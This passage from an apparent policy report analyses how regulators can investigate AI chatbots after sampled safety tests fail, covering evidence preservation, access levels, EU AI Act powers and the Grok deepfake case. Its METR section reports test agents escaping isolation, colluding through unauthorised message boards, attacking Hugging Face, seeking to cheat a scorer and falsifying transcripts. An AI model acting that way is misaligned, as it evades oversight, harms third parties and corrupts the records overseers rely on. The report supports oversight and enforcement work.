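Inspectors should preserve the evidence first, because the product may change within hours even if the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. Before the regulator reveals which answers raised concern, it should order the developer to keep its logs and a working copy of the model, instructions and filters as they were on the day of the test.

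The inspectors then send the nine requests again to both the preserved version and the current one. They need to send each request many times. If a request gets a harmful answer one time in ten, they will usually miss the problem by sending it once, but will find it about 88% of the time by sending it 20 times. If only the preserved version fails, the developer may have fixed the weakness since the test.

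If nobody has checked the judge's marks yet, two experts should separately read the nine answers. Mixing in some acceptable answers helps keep the experts from knowing which ones the judge marked as failures.

The inspectors next test nearby requests, which differ from the failed ones in a single respect. Suppose 30 of the 300 requests came in spreadsheets, and all nine failures are among them. The inspectors write 100 new hazardous questions and send each one both as plain text and in a spreadsheet. If 31 of the spreadsheets get harmful answers but only one of the plain-text questions does, the weakness is in how the product handles spreadsheets.

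To find out why a filter failed to block harmful requests, inspectors need its settings and the scores it gave those requests. Suppose the filter blocks anything that scores 0.6 or more. If the missed requests scored 0.58, the threshold may be slightly too high. If they scored 0.05, the filter processed the text but failed to detect the danger. If they have no score, the text never reached the filter. Each of these problems needs a different repair. The change records should show when the problem began, who approved the change and whether anyone tested it.

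Logs of real use show whether members of the public found the same gap. Inspectors can look for hazardous spreadsheets sent since the change and see whether the developer's monitoring flagged them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also suggests checking how many flags a monitoring system discards before anyone sees them, and whether reviewers respond quickly enough to prevent harm. The proposal concerns AI agents that developers use internally, but the same checks would work for a public chatbot. Since the logs contain private conversations, inspectors should read only what they need.

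Staff can explain things that nobody wrote down, such as what the team does when the filter stops working. They may be less candid in front of a manager, so inspectors should interview them separately and compare their accounts with the written procedures.

The last step is to compare the developer's practice with its published safety framework. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors read release checklists, decision records and logs of escalated problems, and repeat some of the company's own tests. If the developer promised in its framework to test the filter monthly, the inspectors should ask for the last 12 results. Breaking that promise doesn't necessarily breach the legal duty. The safeguards may also be inadequate even if the developer kept all its promises, because it may have promised too little.

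### Four possible findings

| Finding | Meaning | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The safeguards have no fault, and the inspectors find nothing to repair | The failures disappear on rereading or retesting, and the records show no lapse |
| Isolated gap | Otherwise adequate safeguards have one weakness | The failures recur only in narrow conditions, and the developer had sensible checks |
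| Systemic fault | The safeguards as a whole fall short of the duty | The cause affects other safeguards too, or nobody was responsible for noticing it |
| Concealment | Someone at the developer knowingly hid a weakness or misled the regulator | Messages, records or witnesses show both knowledge and an attempt to hide it |

An alarm caused by an isolated gap is also, strictly speaking, a false alarm, because the developer is not at fault. It deserves a separate finding because the developer still needs to fix the gap.

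In the running example, the inspectors might conclude the alarm was false if experts judge six of the nine answers harmless and a fresh sample of 300 contains only two failures. That makes five real failures in 600 requests, within the tolerated rate of 1%. The inspectors would still check that the developer had been maintaining its filters, because a developer with faulty safeguards can also produce a good sample.

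Now suppose that all nine failures are real, involve spreadsheets, and result from an isolated gap. An update 12 days before the test stopped the filter from reading one spreadsheet format. The developer had tested the update on other formats, its monitoring detected the problem after ten days, and engineers were already repairing it when the inspectors arrived.

A systemic fault could also produce the same update and nine answers. Perhaps nobody tested the update, monitoring alerts went to an employee who had left in the spring, and the same team had neglected two other filters for months.

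For concealment, suppose the regulator sent half its requests through an account it had declared to the developer and half through ordinary accounts, and all nine failures came from the ordinary accounts. If the developer treated both halves alike, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. The inspectors then find a rule that gives the declared account a stricter filter. The rule doesn't prove concealment, because an engineer may have moved the regulator to newer servers, which use the stricter filter, just to give it more capacity. Messages about why the engineer created the rule would be much better evidence. Missing logs are also ambiguous, since companies routinely delete old ones, but a deletion after the preservation order is hard to explain innocently.

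A company might hide a small gap as well as a serious fault, so inspectors may find concealment alongside either one. If the evidence doesn't show whether the cause was a gap or a fault, the inspectors should report that they could not determine it.

### When an inspection may widen

If inspectors could look at everything after every alarm, a false alarm would be much more disruptive, and developers would have good reason to resist inspections. But inspectors who could look only at the nine answers would miss most systemic faults. A reasonable compromise is to let them trace the cause into any area, provided they record the evidence connecting it to each new one.

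If the faulty spreadsheet reader is also part of three other products, the inspectors should test those products. If the team responsible for it neglected one filter, the inspectors should check the team's other filters. If someone falsified the records, the inspectors have to verify by other means anything that depends on those records, which may justify a much wider inspection. But the spreadsheet problem alone gives them no reason to examine how the company protects its models from theft. If they find an unrelated and serious danger, the regulator should open a separate case.

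For voluntary assessments, Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that developers grant evaluators' requests for further access unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should explain. When a developer can't refuse, the regulator should have to give reasons as well.

### Which questions each level of access answers

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. Black-box access lets evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes with filters switched off. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the filters' responses, and white-box access is full access to the model. The paper is about testing what models can do, but an inspection of safeguards can use the same levels, along with access to the company itself.

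| Access | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | Do the safeguards still fail? |
| Queries with the filters switched off | Would the model have refused without the filters' help? |
| Filter scores and the model's word probabilities (grey-box) | Did the filter see the request, and how likely is a harmful answer next time? |
| Weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and other internals (white-box) | Does the model have hidden abilities or a backdoor? |
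| Internal records and staff | What did the developer know, and what did it do? |
| Live infrastructure | Did the inspectors test the system that the public uses, and are the logs complete? |

Deeper technical access isn't always more useful. An inspector couldn't tell from the model's weights, for example, that the filter's alerts go to someone who has left the company. Weights are also among a developer's most valuable secrets, so inspectors should ask for them only when they need them to answer a specific question.

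Inspectors could learn from a list of safeguards that a filter exists, and from the filter's measured error rates how well it should work. But they would probably need direct access to the filter or its logs to discover that it isn't receiving any text from spreadsheets.

How much an inspection can examine also depends on time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week in 2025. In a week, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

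### The European Commission's access to models

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can obtain access to a general-purpose AI model it wants to evaluate. Article 2 requires the Commission to specify in a decision what access it wants, by what technical means, under what conditions and by when. The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, so a provider can't comply by offering an interface too slow to handle thousands of requests.

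The access must suit the evaluation's purpose. It may include programming interfaces, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. The Commission can request every level of access the provider's employees have, and the wording doesn't limit it to that. Providers must ensure that technical or other constraints don't materially impede the evaluation.

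The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging that could track its access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. But some safeguards, such as account bans, need logs to work, so the Commission may have to test them separately with logging on. It should keep its own record of what its evaluators did, in case of a later dispute or security problem.

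Article 2 concerns access to the model and the systems around it. It doesn't mention interviews or records of who approved a change, so the Commission may need other powers to get the evidence needed to tell an isolated gap from a systemic fault.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. Under Article 3, it must consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission. An old contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This flexibility is probably necessary, since few people have the relevant expertise and many of them have worked with AI companies.

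Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment and protect confidential information. The provider can object to an expert by submitting its reasons, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end an appointment if the expert's independence is in serious doubt, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if the provider clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

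Article 4 lets the Commission select experts through an open call and keep a standing list from which it can appoint them without a further selection procedure. It can also directly appoint members of the scientific panel set up under the AI Act, or use a procedure under the EU's financial rules. A standing list would be especially useful after an alarm, because evidence could disappear during a long search for experts.

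### Security, trade secrets and burden

Developers worry that every extra person with access to their systems gives attackers another way in. Someone who stole an evaluator's login could copy a model's weights or remove its safeguards. The usual response is to do the most sensitive work at the developer's offices, on its computers, and let nobody take copies away. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that this can be safer than remote access, which often requires developers to expose credentials over the internet.

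On-site work makes it harder to protect trade secrets, because inspectors may overhear conversations or learn how engineers solve problems. Developers can keep inspectors away from unrelated work, and the regulator can restrict where they take jobs afterwards. For example, certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from an institution they supervised. With strong restrictions, inspectors might in some respects pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. But some risk always remains, because an inspector who visits several developers can't forget what they learned at the first.

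These protections can also weaken the inspection. If the developer escorts the inspectors everywhere and records each file they open, it learns what they suspect, and employees may be afraid to talk to them. The regulator could instead keep the detailed access log and let the developer see it after the inspection, or sooner if there is a security problem.

Developers also fear bad publicity and lawsuits. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear such risks, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would provide no assurance. These risks are a stronger objection to voluntary assessments, which expose only the companies that agree to them, than to inspections that apply to all developers.

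Finally, inspections take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. Standard agreements and a single contact person can reduce the work, and targeting reduces it further because the alarm limits what the inspectors need. To investigate the spreadsheets, they might need one filter's records, a few weeks of logs and interviews with a handful of employees.

### Two proposals for outside auditors

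*Frontier AI Auditing* and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* both propose giving outsiders much deeper access than they usually have now. A regulator could borrow from both, though neither is a plan for a regulator that can compel cooperation.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, and define four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit can provide:

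- AAL-1 takes from a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. Auditors test several versions through an interface, interview key staff and receive limited internal information.
- AAL-2 takes at least several months and also covers company practices. Auditors get grey-box access, internal records and interviews across several departments, and check that the model they tested is the one in use.
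- AAL-3 lasts for years, with white-box access and authority to examine any area of concern.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification designed to detect active deception.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable, AAL-2 a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and the two highest levels not yet feasible. They warned that audits at the lower levels may detect mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. A targeted inspection with similar access may do somewhat better because it has a specific lead to follow, such as nine failures that occurred only on ordinary accounts.

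*Embedded Assessments* would instead place evaluators inside the company continuously, with access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. At a minimum, they would examine how the developer monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents can do, and whether its models behave as intended. This minimum excludes the filters on a public chatbot, which Brundage and colleagues' broader audits would cover. But evaluators who are always present can notice changes that happen between audits. To keep them from growing too close to the company, colleagues who work elsewhere could review their findings.

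Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that, in a March 2026 pilot, one employee of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that would have been very hard to notice without knowing the company's infrastructure. A sample of a chatbot's answers would be unlikely to reveal such weaknesses.

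Both papers recommend extra reviews after serious incidents and major changes. Charnock, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many such events are visible only inside the company, so outsiders depend on the developer to report them. With sampled tests, a regulator can trigger a review without relying on the developer's honesty. If evaluators were already working inside the company when a test raised an alarm, they could start looking for the cause much sooner.

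### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's next investigation shows how much depends on the questions investigators are allowed to ask. It was a response to an incident rather than to a sampled test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI's offices.

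They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and around 700 of them joined the attack. The transcripts also gave evidence of the agents' motive, which an outsider could not have seen. The agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, which led them to look for ways to cheat.

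The investigators learned more because they questioned the evidence they received. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Inspectors could similarly check a chatbot developer's logs by looking for a random sample of the regulator's own test requests.

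The investigation had other gaps. The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's infrastructure directly. Agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

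The investigation's biggest limitation was its scope. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the planned repairs would work. The investigation therefore showed that something had gone badly wrong, but could not show whether OpenAI had an isolated gap or a systemic fault. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. This would have given an inspector good reason to widen the investigation, but the agreed questions excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

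METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the removals noted in the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. A regulator that doesn't need an invitation has less reason to worry about this.

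A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. They suggested that legislation should force AI companies to accept neutral investigations after sufficiently serious incidents.

METR thinks a full investigation, which would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess the planned repairs, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Narrower investigations can establish basic facts sooner. A regulator could divide an inspection in the same way, first finding out whether the harm is continuing and then taking longer to determine whether the developer is at fault.

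## How regulators respond to an alarm

A regulator that finds nine failures in 300 requests can write to the developer, send inspectors or, in an extreme case, take the chatbot off the market. Some of these responses would do much more harm than others to a developer whose safeguards turn out to be adequate, so the regulator should require more evidence for the more harmful ones.

### Seven responses and the evidence they need

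| Response | Evidence the regulator should have | Power over AI models in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | An alarm, even an unconfirmed one | Article 91 |
| Retest | An alarm, even an unconfirmed one | None needed for a public product; Article 92 for deeper access |
| Inspection | Confirmed failures that chance is unlikely to explain, or one confirmed severe failure | Article 92 |
| Commitments by the developer | A weakness that the developer accepts, and a way to check the repair | Article 93 |
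| Ordered repair | A weakness that recurs in tests, with a known cause | Article 93 |
| Restriction or withdrawal | A risk of serious harm that a repair would not remove in time | Article 93, or interim measures |
| Fine | A fault, and proof of intent or negligence | Article 101 |

The table lists responses roughly from lightest to heaviest, but a regulator may use them in a different order. It may have to impose a restriction before the evidence is complete, because a restriction prevents future harm. It can decide about a fine months later, since a fine punishes past conduct and delay does little to weaken it.

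A regulator should also have more evidence for a response that depends on more assumptions about what went wrong. Written questions depend on very few, so an alarm is enough to justify them even if some of the nine failures turn out to be the judge's mistakes. An order to replace the spreadsheet reader depends on the reader being the problem. If it isn't, the developer spends weeks replacing a component that works while the real weakness goes unfixed.

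Most cases should end with one of the lighter responses. In 2025 Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, reviewed 104 risk assessments from online services. It had 11 serious concerns and took one case to formal remediation. Ofcom was reading documents rather than testing products, so a sampled test might produce quite different proportions. The figures also don't show how many of the serious concerns ended in a repair that somebody had checked.

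### The AI Act's powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission most of these powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, and the AI Office exercises them. The Act's scientific panel has to meet the lowest standard of evidence. *Article 90*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give the relevant facts and its reasons, and it can include information it gathered itself.

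A failed sample could supply those facts. The requirement that the risk exist at EU level is harder to meet, and nine answers about one hazard might not be enough. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) reports that the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 and that an alert needs a simple majority of them. An alert allows the Commission to use its other powers but doesn't oblige it to, and the Commission can request information without one.

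Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and any other information necessary to assess whether a provider complies. The Commission has to state its purpose, the information it wants, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete reply. It doesn't have to suspect a violation, so this power is well suited to an unconfirmed alarm. In the running example, the regulator might ask which filter reads spreadsheets, when the developer last changed it, and what tests it ran before the change. Even evasive answers would help, because inspectors could later compare them with the logs.

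The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model itself. The office may do so to assess compliance if the information it requested was insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, in particular after an alert from the panel. The office therefore has to request information before it evaluates a model for ordinary compliance, but it can start with an evaluation if a sample suggests a systemic risk.

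These articles concern models and don't mention interviews or visits to a company's offices. A legal briefing on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, describes a further power in Article 75a. When the AI Office inspects an AI system that it supervises directly, it can interview people and visit the provider's premises. These systems include those built by the same company as the underlying model. If a chatbot was made by its model's own developer, the AI Office could therefore look for the people who ignored a filter's alerts. If another company had built the chatbot, national authorities would usually be responsible for it.

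The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- mitigation of a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

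As worded, the condition for mitigation means that a newspaper's test, or a sample that the regulator drew through ordinary accounts, isn't enough to justify ordering a developer to mitigate a systemic risk. The AI Office would have to confirm the problem in a formal evaluation, which could itself include a sampled test. The article attaches no such condition to withdrawing a model, even though that is the most drastic of the three measures. The principle of proportionality partly fills this gap.

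The AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make its commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. A binding commitment is safer than the informal promise that won Supreme Beef its extra 60 days, but only if somebody checks that the provider keeps it.

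Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which a sampled test can't show on its own. Ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model is much easier to prove, and the Commission can fine a provider for either even if its safeguards are excellent.

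### The developer's right to answer

Before the European Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The implementing regulation it adopted in July 2026 gives the provider at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission can extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons, and can disregard anything that arrives late.

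Three weeks is enough time for a developer to dispute how a judge scored nine answers, but it would be a short time to repeat a test of 3,000 requests or hire experts to rescore it. The regulator should therefore be ready to grant extensions when the case depends on statistics.

The provider can ask to see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. Until then, the Commission does not have to reveal which answers caused concern. The provider then receives every document the findings mention, except for confidential passages. A few outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the rest of the file without redactions if they promise not to pass it on, but they cannot see the Commission's internal documents.

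If a regulator cites the sample in its preliminary findings, the developer will probably learn at least some of the test requests, so a regulator that reuses its requests should stop using any that it cites as evidence. It should also keep the full set of answers, the scoring guide and the record of how it drew the sample, because a developer can't respond properly to a failure rate it can't check.

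The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. The Commission therefore has little reason to rush to impose a fine while it is still unsure why a chatbot failed.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them later that month, though sources disagree about the date. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, while the briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August.

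One group of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled the requests "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq's briefing, companies need not answer a simple request about an AI system, but under Article 91 a provider "shall supply" information about a general-purpose model.

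Neither group arose from a sampled test. The first followed a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to officials in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Both companies then voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The companies in the second group had failed to publish a document, an omission anyone can confirm by looking for it.

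In *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, a report by the Portuguese newspaper ECO, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic again on Friday, 6 November, with more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

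In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources said the questions about the incidents dated from October. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

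Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were still being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Sampling a public chatbot would avoid this dispute, since the product is already on the market, but it would have revealed nothing about agents misbehaving in OpenAI's internal tests.

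The Commission may soon have test results of its own. It is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models and is discussing them with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), a report in the German trade publication etailment. Until it uses these environments, its alarms come mostly from companies' own reports, missing paperwork and journalists.

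### Grok and the undressed photographs

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it often did so in public replies. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* traces the surge of images to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

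Several outside groups measured the problem in different ways. Reuters looked through public requests on X and found at least 21 cases in which Grok had fully complied, according to Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*. This shows that the safeguards could fail, but not how often. AI Forensics, a research group, studied posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and 2% showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Google's Gemini, an AI model, judged their ages, so a regulator would want people to check those images before relying on the 2% figure.

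The largest figures came from CCDH, the campaign group behind the test of ten chatbots. It put the total at about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to *Στο στόχαστρο της Κομισιόν η πλατφόρμα Χ του Ιλον Μασκ* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. Whether a particular image is illegal is a separate question, but even if researchers had misjudged most of the 23,000, thousands would remain.

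Regulators reacted quickly. On 5 January 2026 a European Commission spokesman told reporters "This is illegal" (Fortune, 2026). The same day, Ofcom contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users in Britain. X replied in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. California's attorney general opened an investigation that month and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

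The spokesman's remark was about the images, but the two European investigations are about X's conduct, which is harder to judge. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risks before changing its service, took appropriate steps to keep illegal content from users, and removed it quickly. The Commission, as quoted in Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk assessment beforehand, as the DSA requires for such changes.

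X's risk reports may matter more than the images in establishing a breach. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. X could dispute that reading, but if the reading is right, the Commission can find a breach without knowing Grok's failure rate, much as it did with Temu.

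While these cases were beginning, X restricted the feature, first limiting it to paying subscribers on 8 January. It later announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. A Commission official told reporters that these steps did not remove the wider concerns.

Both European cases have moved much more slowly since then. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its investigation in October, nine months after opening it. In early December, Vergnolle still described the Commission's case as undecided.

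### Whether the fix worked

After X announced its new limits, nine Reuters reporters tested when Grok would still sexualise people without their consent (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). The reporters, six men and three women, sent 98 prompts, according to TechStory, a news site. They uploaded photographs of clothed people and often told Grok that the people pictured had not consented, were vulnerable or would feel humiliated.

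Malwarebytes, a security company that summarised the results, reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round (82%) and 29 of 43 in the second (67%). A developer could present this as progress. To check, a regulator can divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error, the typical size of a difference caused by chance alone. The two rounds together give 74 images from 98 prompts, or 75.5%, so:

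z = (0.818 − 0.674) / √(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) ≈ 1.6

If Grok had not changed between the rounds, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 10% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 32 percentage points to a rise of about 3, so the results are consistent with a large improvement but don't establish one.

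This calculation treats the 98 prompts as independent, but nine reporters wrote them and often reused similar scenarios. If each reporter sent an equal share of each round, and results from the same reporter had a correlation of 0.3, the two rounds would provide about as much information as 22 and 20 independent prompts. z would then fall to about 1.1, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 28% of the time. If the reporters used the same photographs and wording in both rounds, comparing the results pair by pair could recover some of the lost precision, but this would require the result of every prompt.

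Both rounds also came after X had announced its curbs. Reuters had no matching round from before the announcement, so even a clear fall between the two rounds would not have shown that the curbs worked.

The second round is much better evidence about whether a problem remained. The safeguard failed 29 times in 43, or about 67%. If the prompts are independent, the interval around that rate runs from about 52% to 80%. Correcting for related prompts lowers the bottom end to about 46%. The rate applies only to scenarios like the reporters' own, but a reliable safeguard would not plausibly fail this often by chance.

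The same prompts produced refusals from systems made by OpenAI, Google and Meta. This comparison helps show that better safeguards were feasible, which matters under a duty to take appropriate steps. A regulator would still have to check that the other systems were not also refusing harmless edits.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 82% to 67%, a regulator would need about 140 independent prompts in each round of testing. It should draw both rounds from the same sampling frame and run one on the version that existed before the developer's repair. That may require a preserved copy, which is another reason to order the developer to keep one.

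### Powers in the United States

US federal law has no counterpart to Article 92 that would let an agency inspect an AI developer because its chatbot did badly in a sampled test. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers under consumer protection laws. If a company advertised its safeguards as highly reliable and a test showed otherwise, either could reasonably investigate. But they would not be required to act at any particular failure rate, and they would be investigating possible deception rather than conducting a routine safety inspection.

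State AI laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law uses a bad test result to trigger an inspection or a compulsory audit.

This is a choice about AI rather than a general American objection to the method, since the US Food Safety and Inspection Service has for years used failed Salmonella samples to trigger reviews of meat plants. A state could do something similar by authorising an agency to test public chatbots and demand specified records after an alarm. The agency wouldn't need the power to punish anyone based on the sample.

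### Naming the developer early

When a sample raises an alarm, a regulator must decide whether to tell the public before confirming the result. Publishing early lets parents and business customers protect themselves and encourages others to repeat the test. It can also damage a company whose safeguards are sound, and may show attackers where the weakness is.

How often a regulator would name the wrong company depends on the base rate. In the earlier example, 58% of first alarms were right when 5% of products were faulty, and only 21% when 1% were. Suppose early publication prevents *S* units of harm if the alarm is right and does *B* units of damage if it is false. Publishing is worthwhile on average when

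*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is right. At 58%, the harm prevented has to be at least 0.7 times the damage from a false alarm. At 21%, it has to be almost four times as large. An independent second sample usually takes days rather than months and raises *p* considerably, so for most hazards it makes sense to wait for it.

The Grok case was different because the images were already public. Ofcom therefore revealed little about the failures by naming X, and staying silent would have suggested that nobody was acting. The Commission, by contrast, did not name the recipients of its first AI Act requests. Euronews had named OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, and Virkkunen named them herself in November.

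A regulator should therefore expect the names to get out, and should have an accurate statement ready. It can say that a sample produced more failures than the threshold allows, that it has asked the developer to explain, and that it has not found a fault. It should leave out the requests that got past the safeguards. If the weakness might affect other companies' products, the regulator can warn those companies privately.

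### Acting before the inspection is over

Some harms are too serious to continue while inspectors look for the cause. According to New York Times and CCDH figures cited by The Decoder, Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. Ofcom opened a formal investigation only a week after first contacting X, but at 200,000 images a day, Grok would have produced another 1.4 million in that week if X had not restricted the feature in the meantime.

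Before imposing a temporary restriction, the regulator needs to know whether the failures are real, severe and continuing. Whether the developer is at fault matters less, although uncertainty about fault is the usual argument against acting early. The people in the photographs suffer the same harm whether the cause is years of neglect or one bad update at a careful company.

Suppose that such failures would do 20 units of harm during an inspection, and that switching off the feature for the same period would cause the developer and its users a loss of 2 units. If the restriction stops the harm completely, it is worthwhile when the chance that the failures are real and continuing is above 10%. If the failures would do only 2 units of harm, the restriction is never worthwhile. The regulator can reduce the loss by restricting as little as possible, for instance by blocking spreadsheet uploads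 instead of the whole chatbot.

EU law sets a different test. The Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find that the evidence at first sight points to an infringement (a prima facie finding). A confirmed sample might be enough for that finding if the developer has a duty to achieve a particular outcome. If the duty is to assess and reduce risks, the Commission would probably need more evidence, such as a missing risk assessment.

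A severe but isolated gap at a company that has met all its obligations would not meet this test. The Commission would have to use Article 93 or persuade the developer to switch the feature off voluntarily. Most careful developers would probably agree to switch it off, since they don't want to help anyone build a weapon.

In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, British law lets Ofcom ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. The court can make an interim order, but only if it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. Requiring a court order protects companies from a regulator's mistakes but adds some delay.

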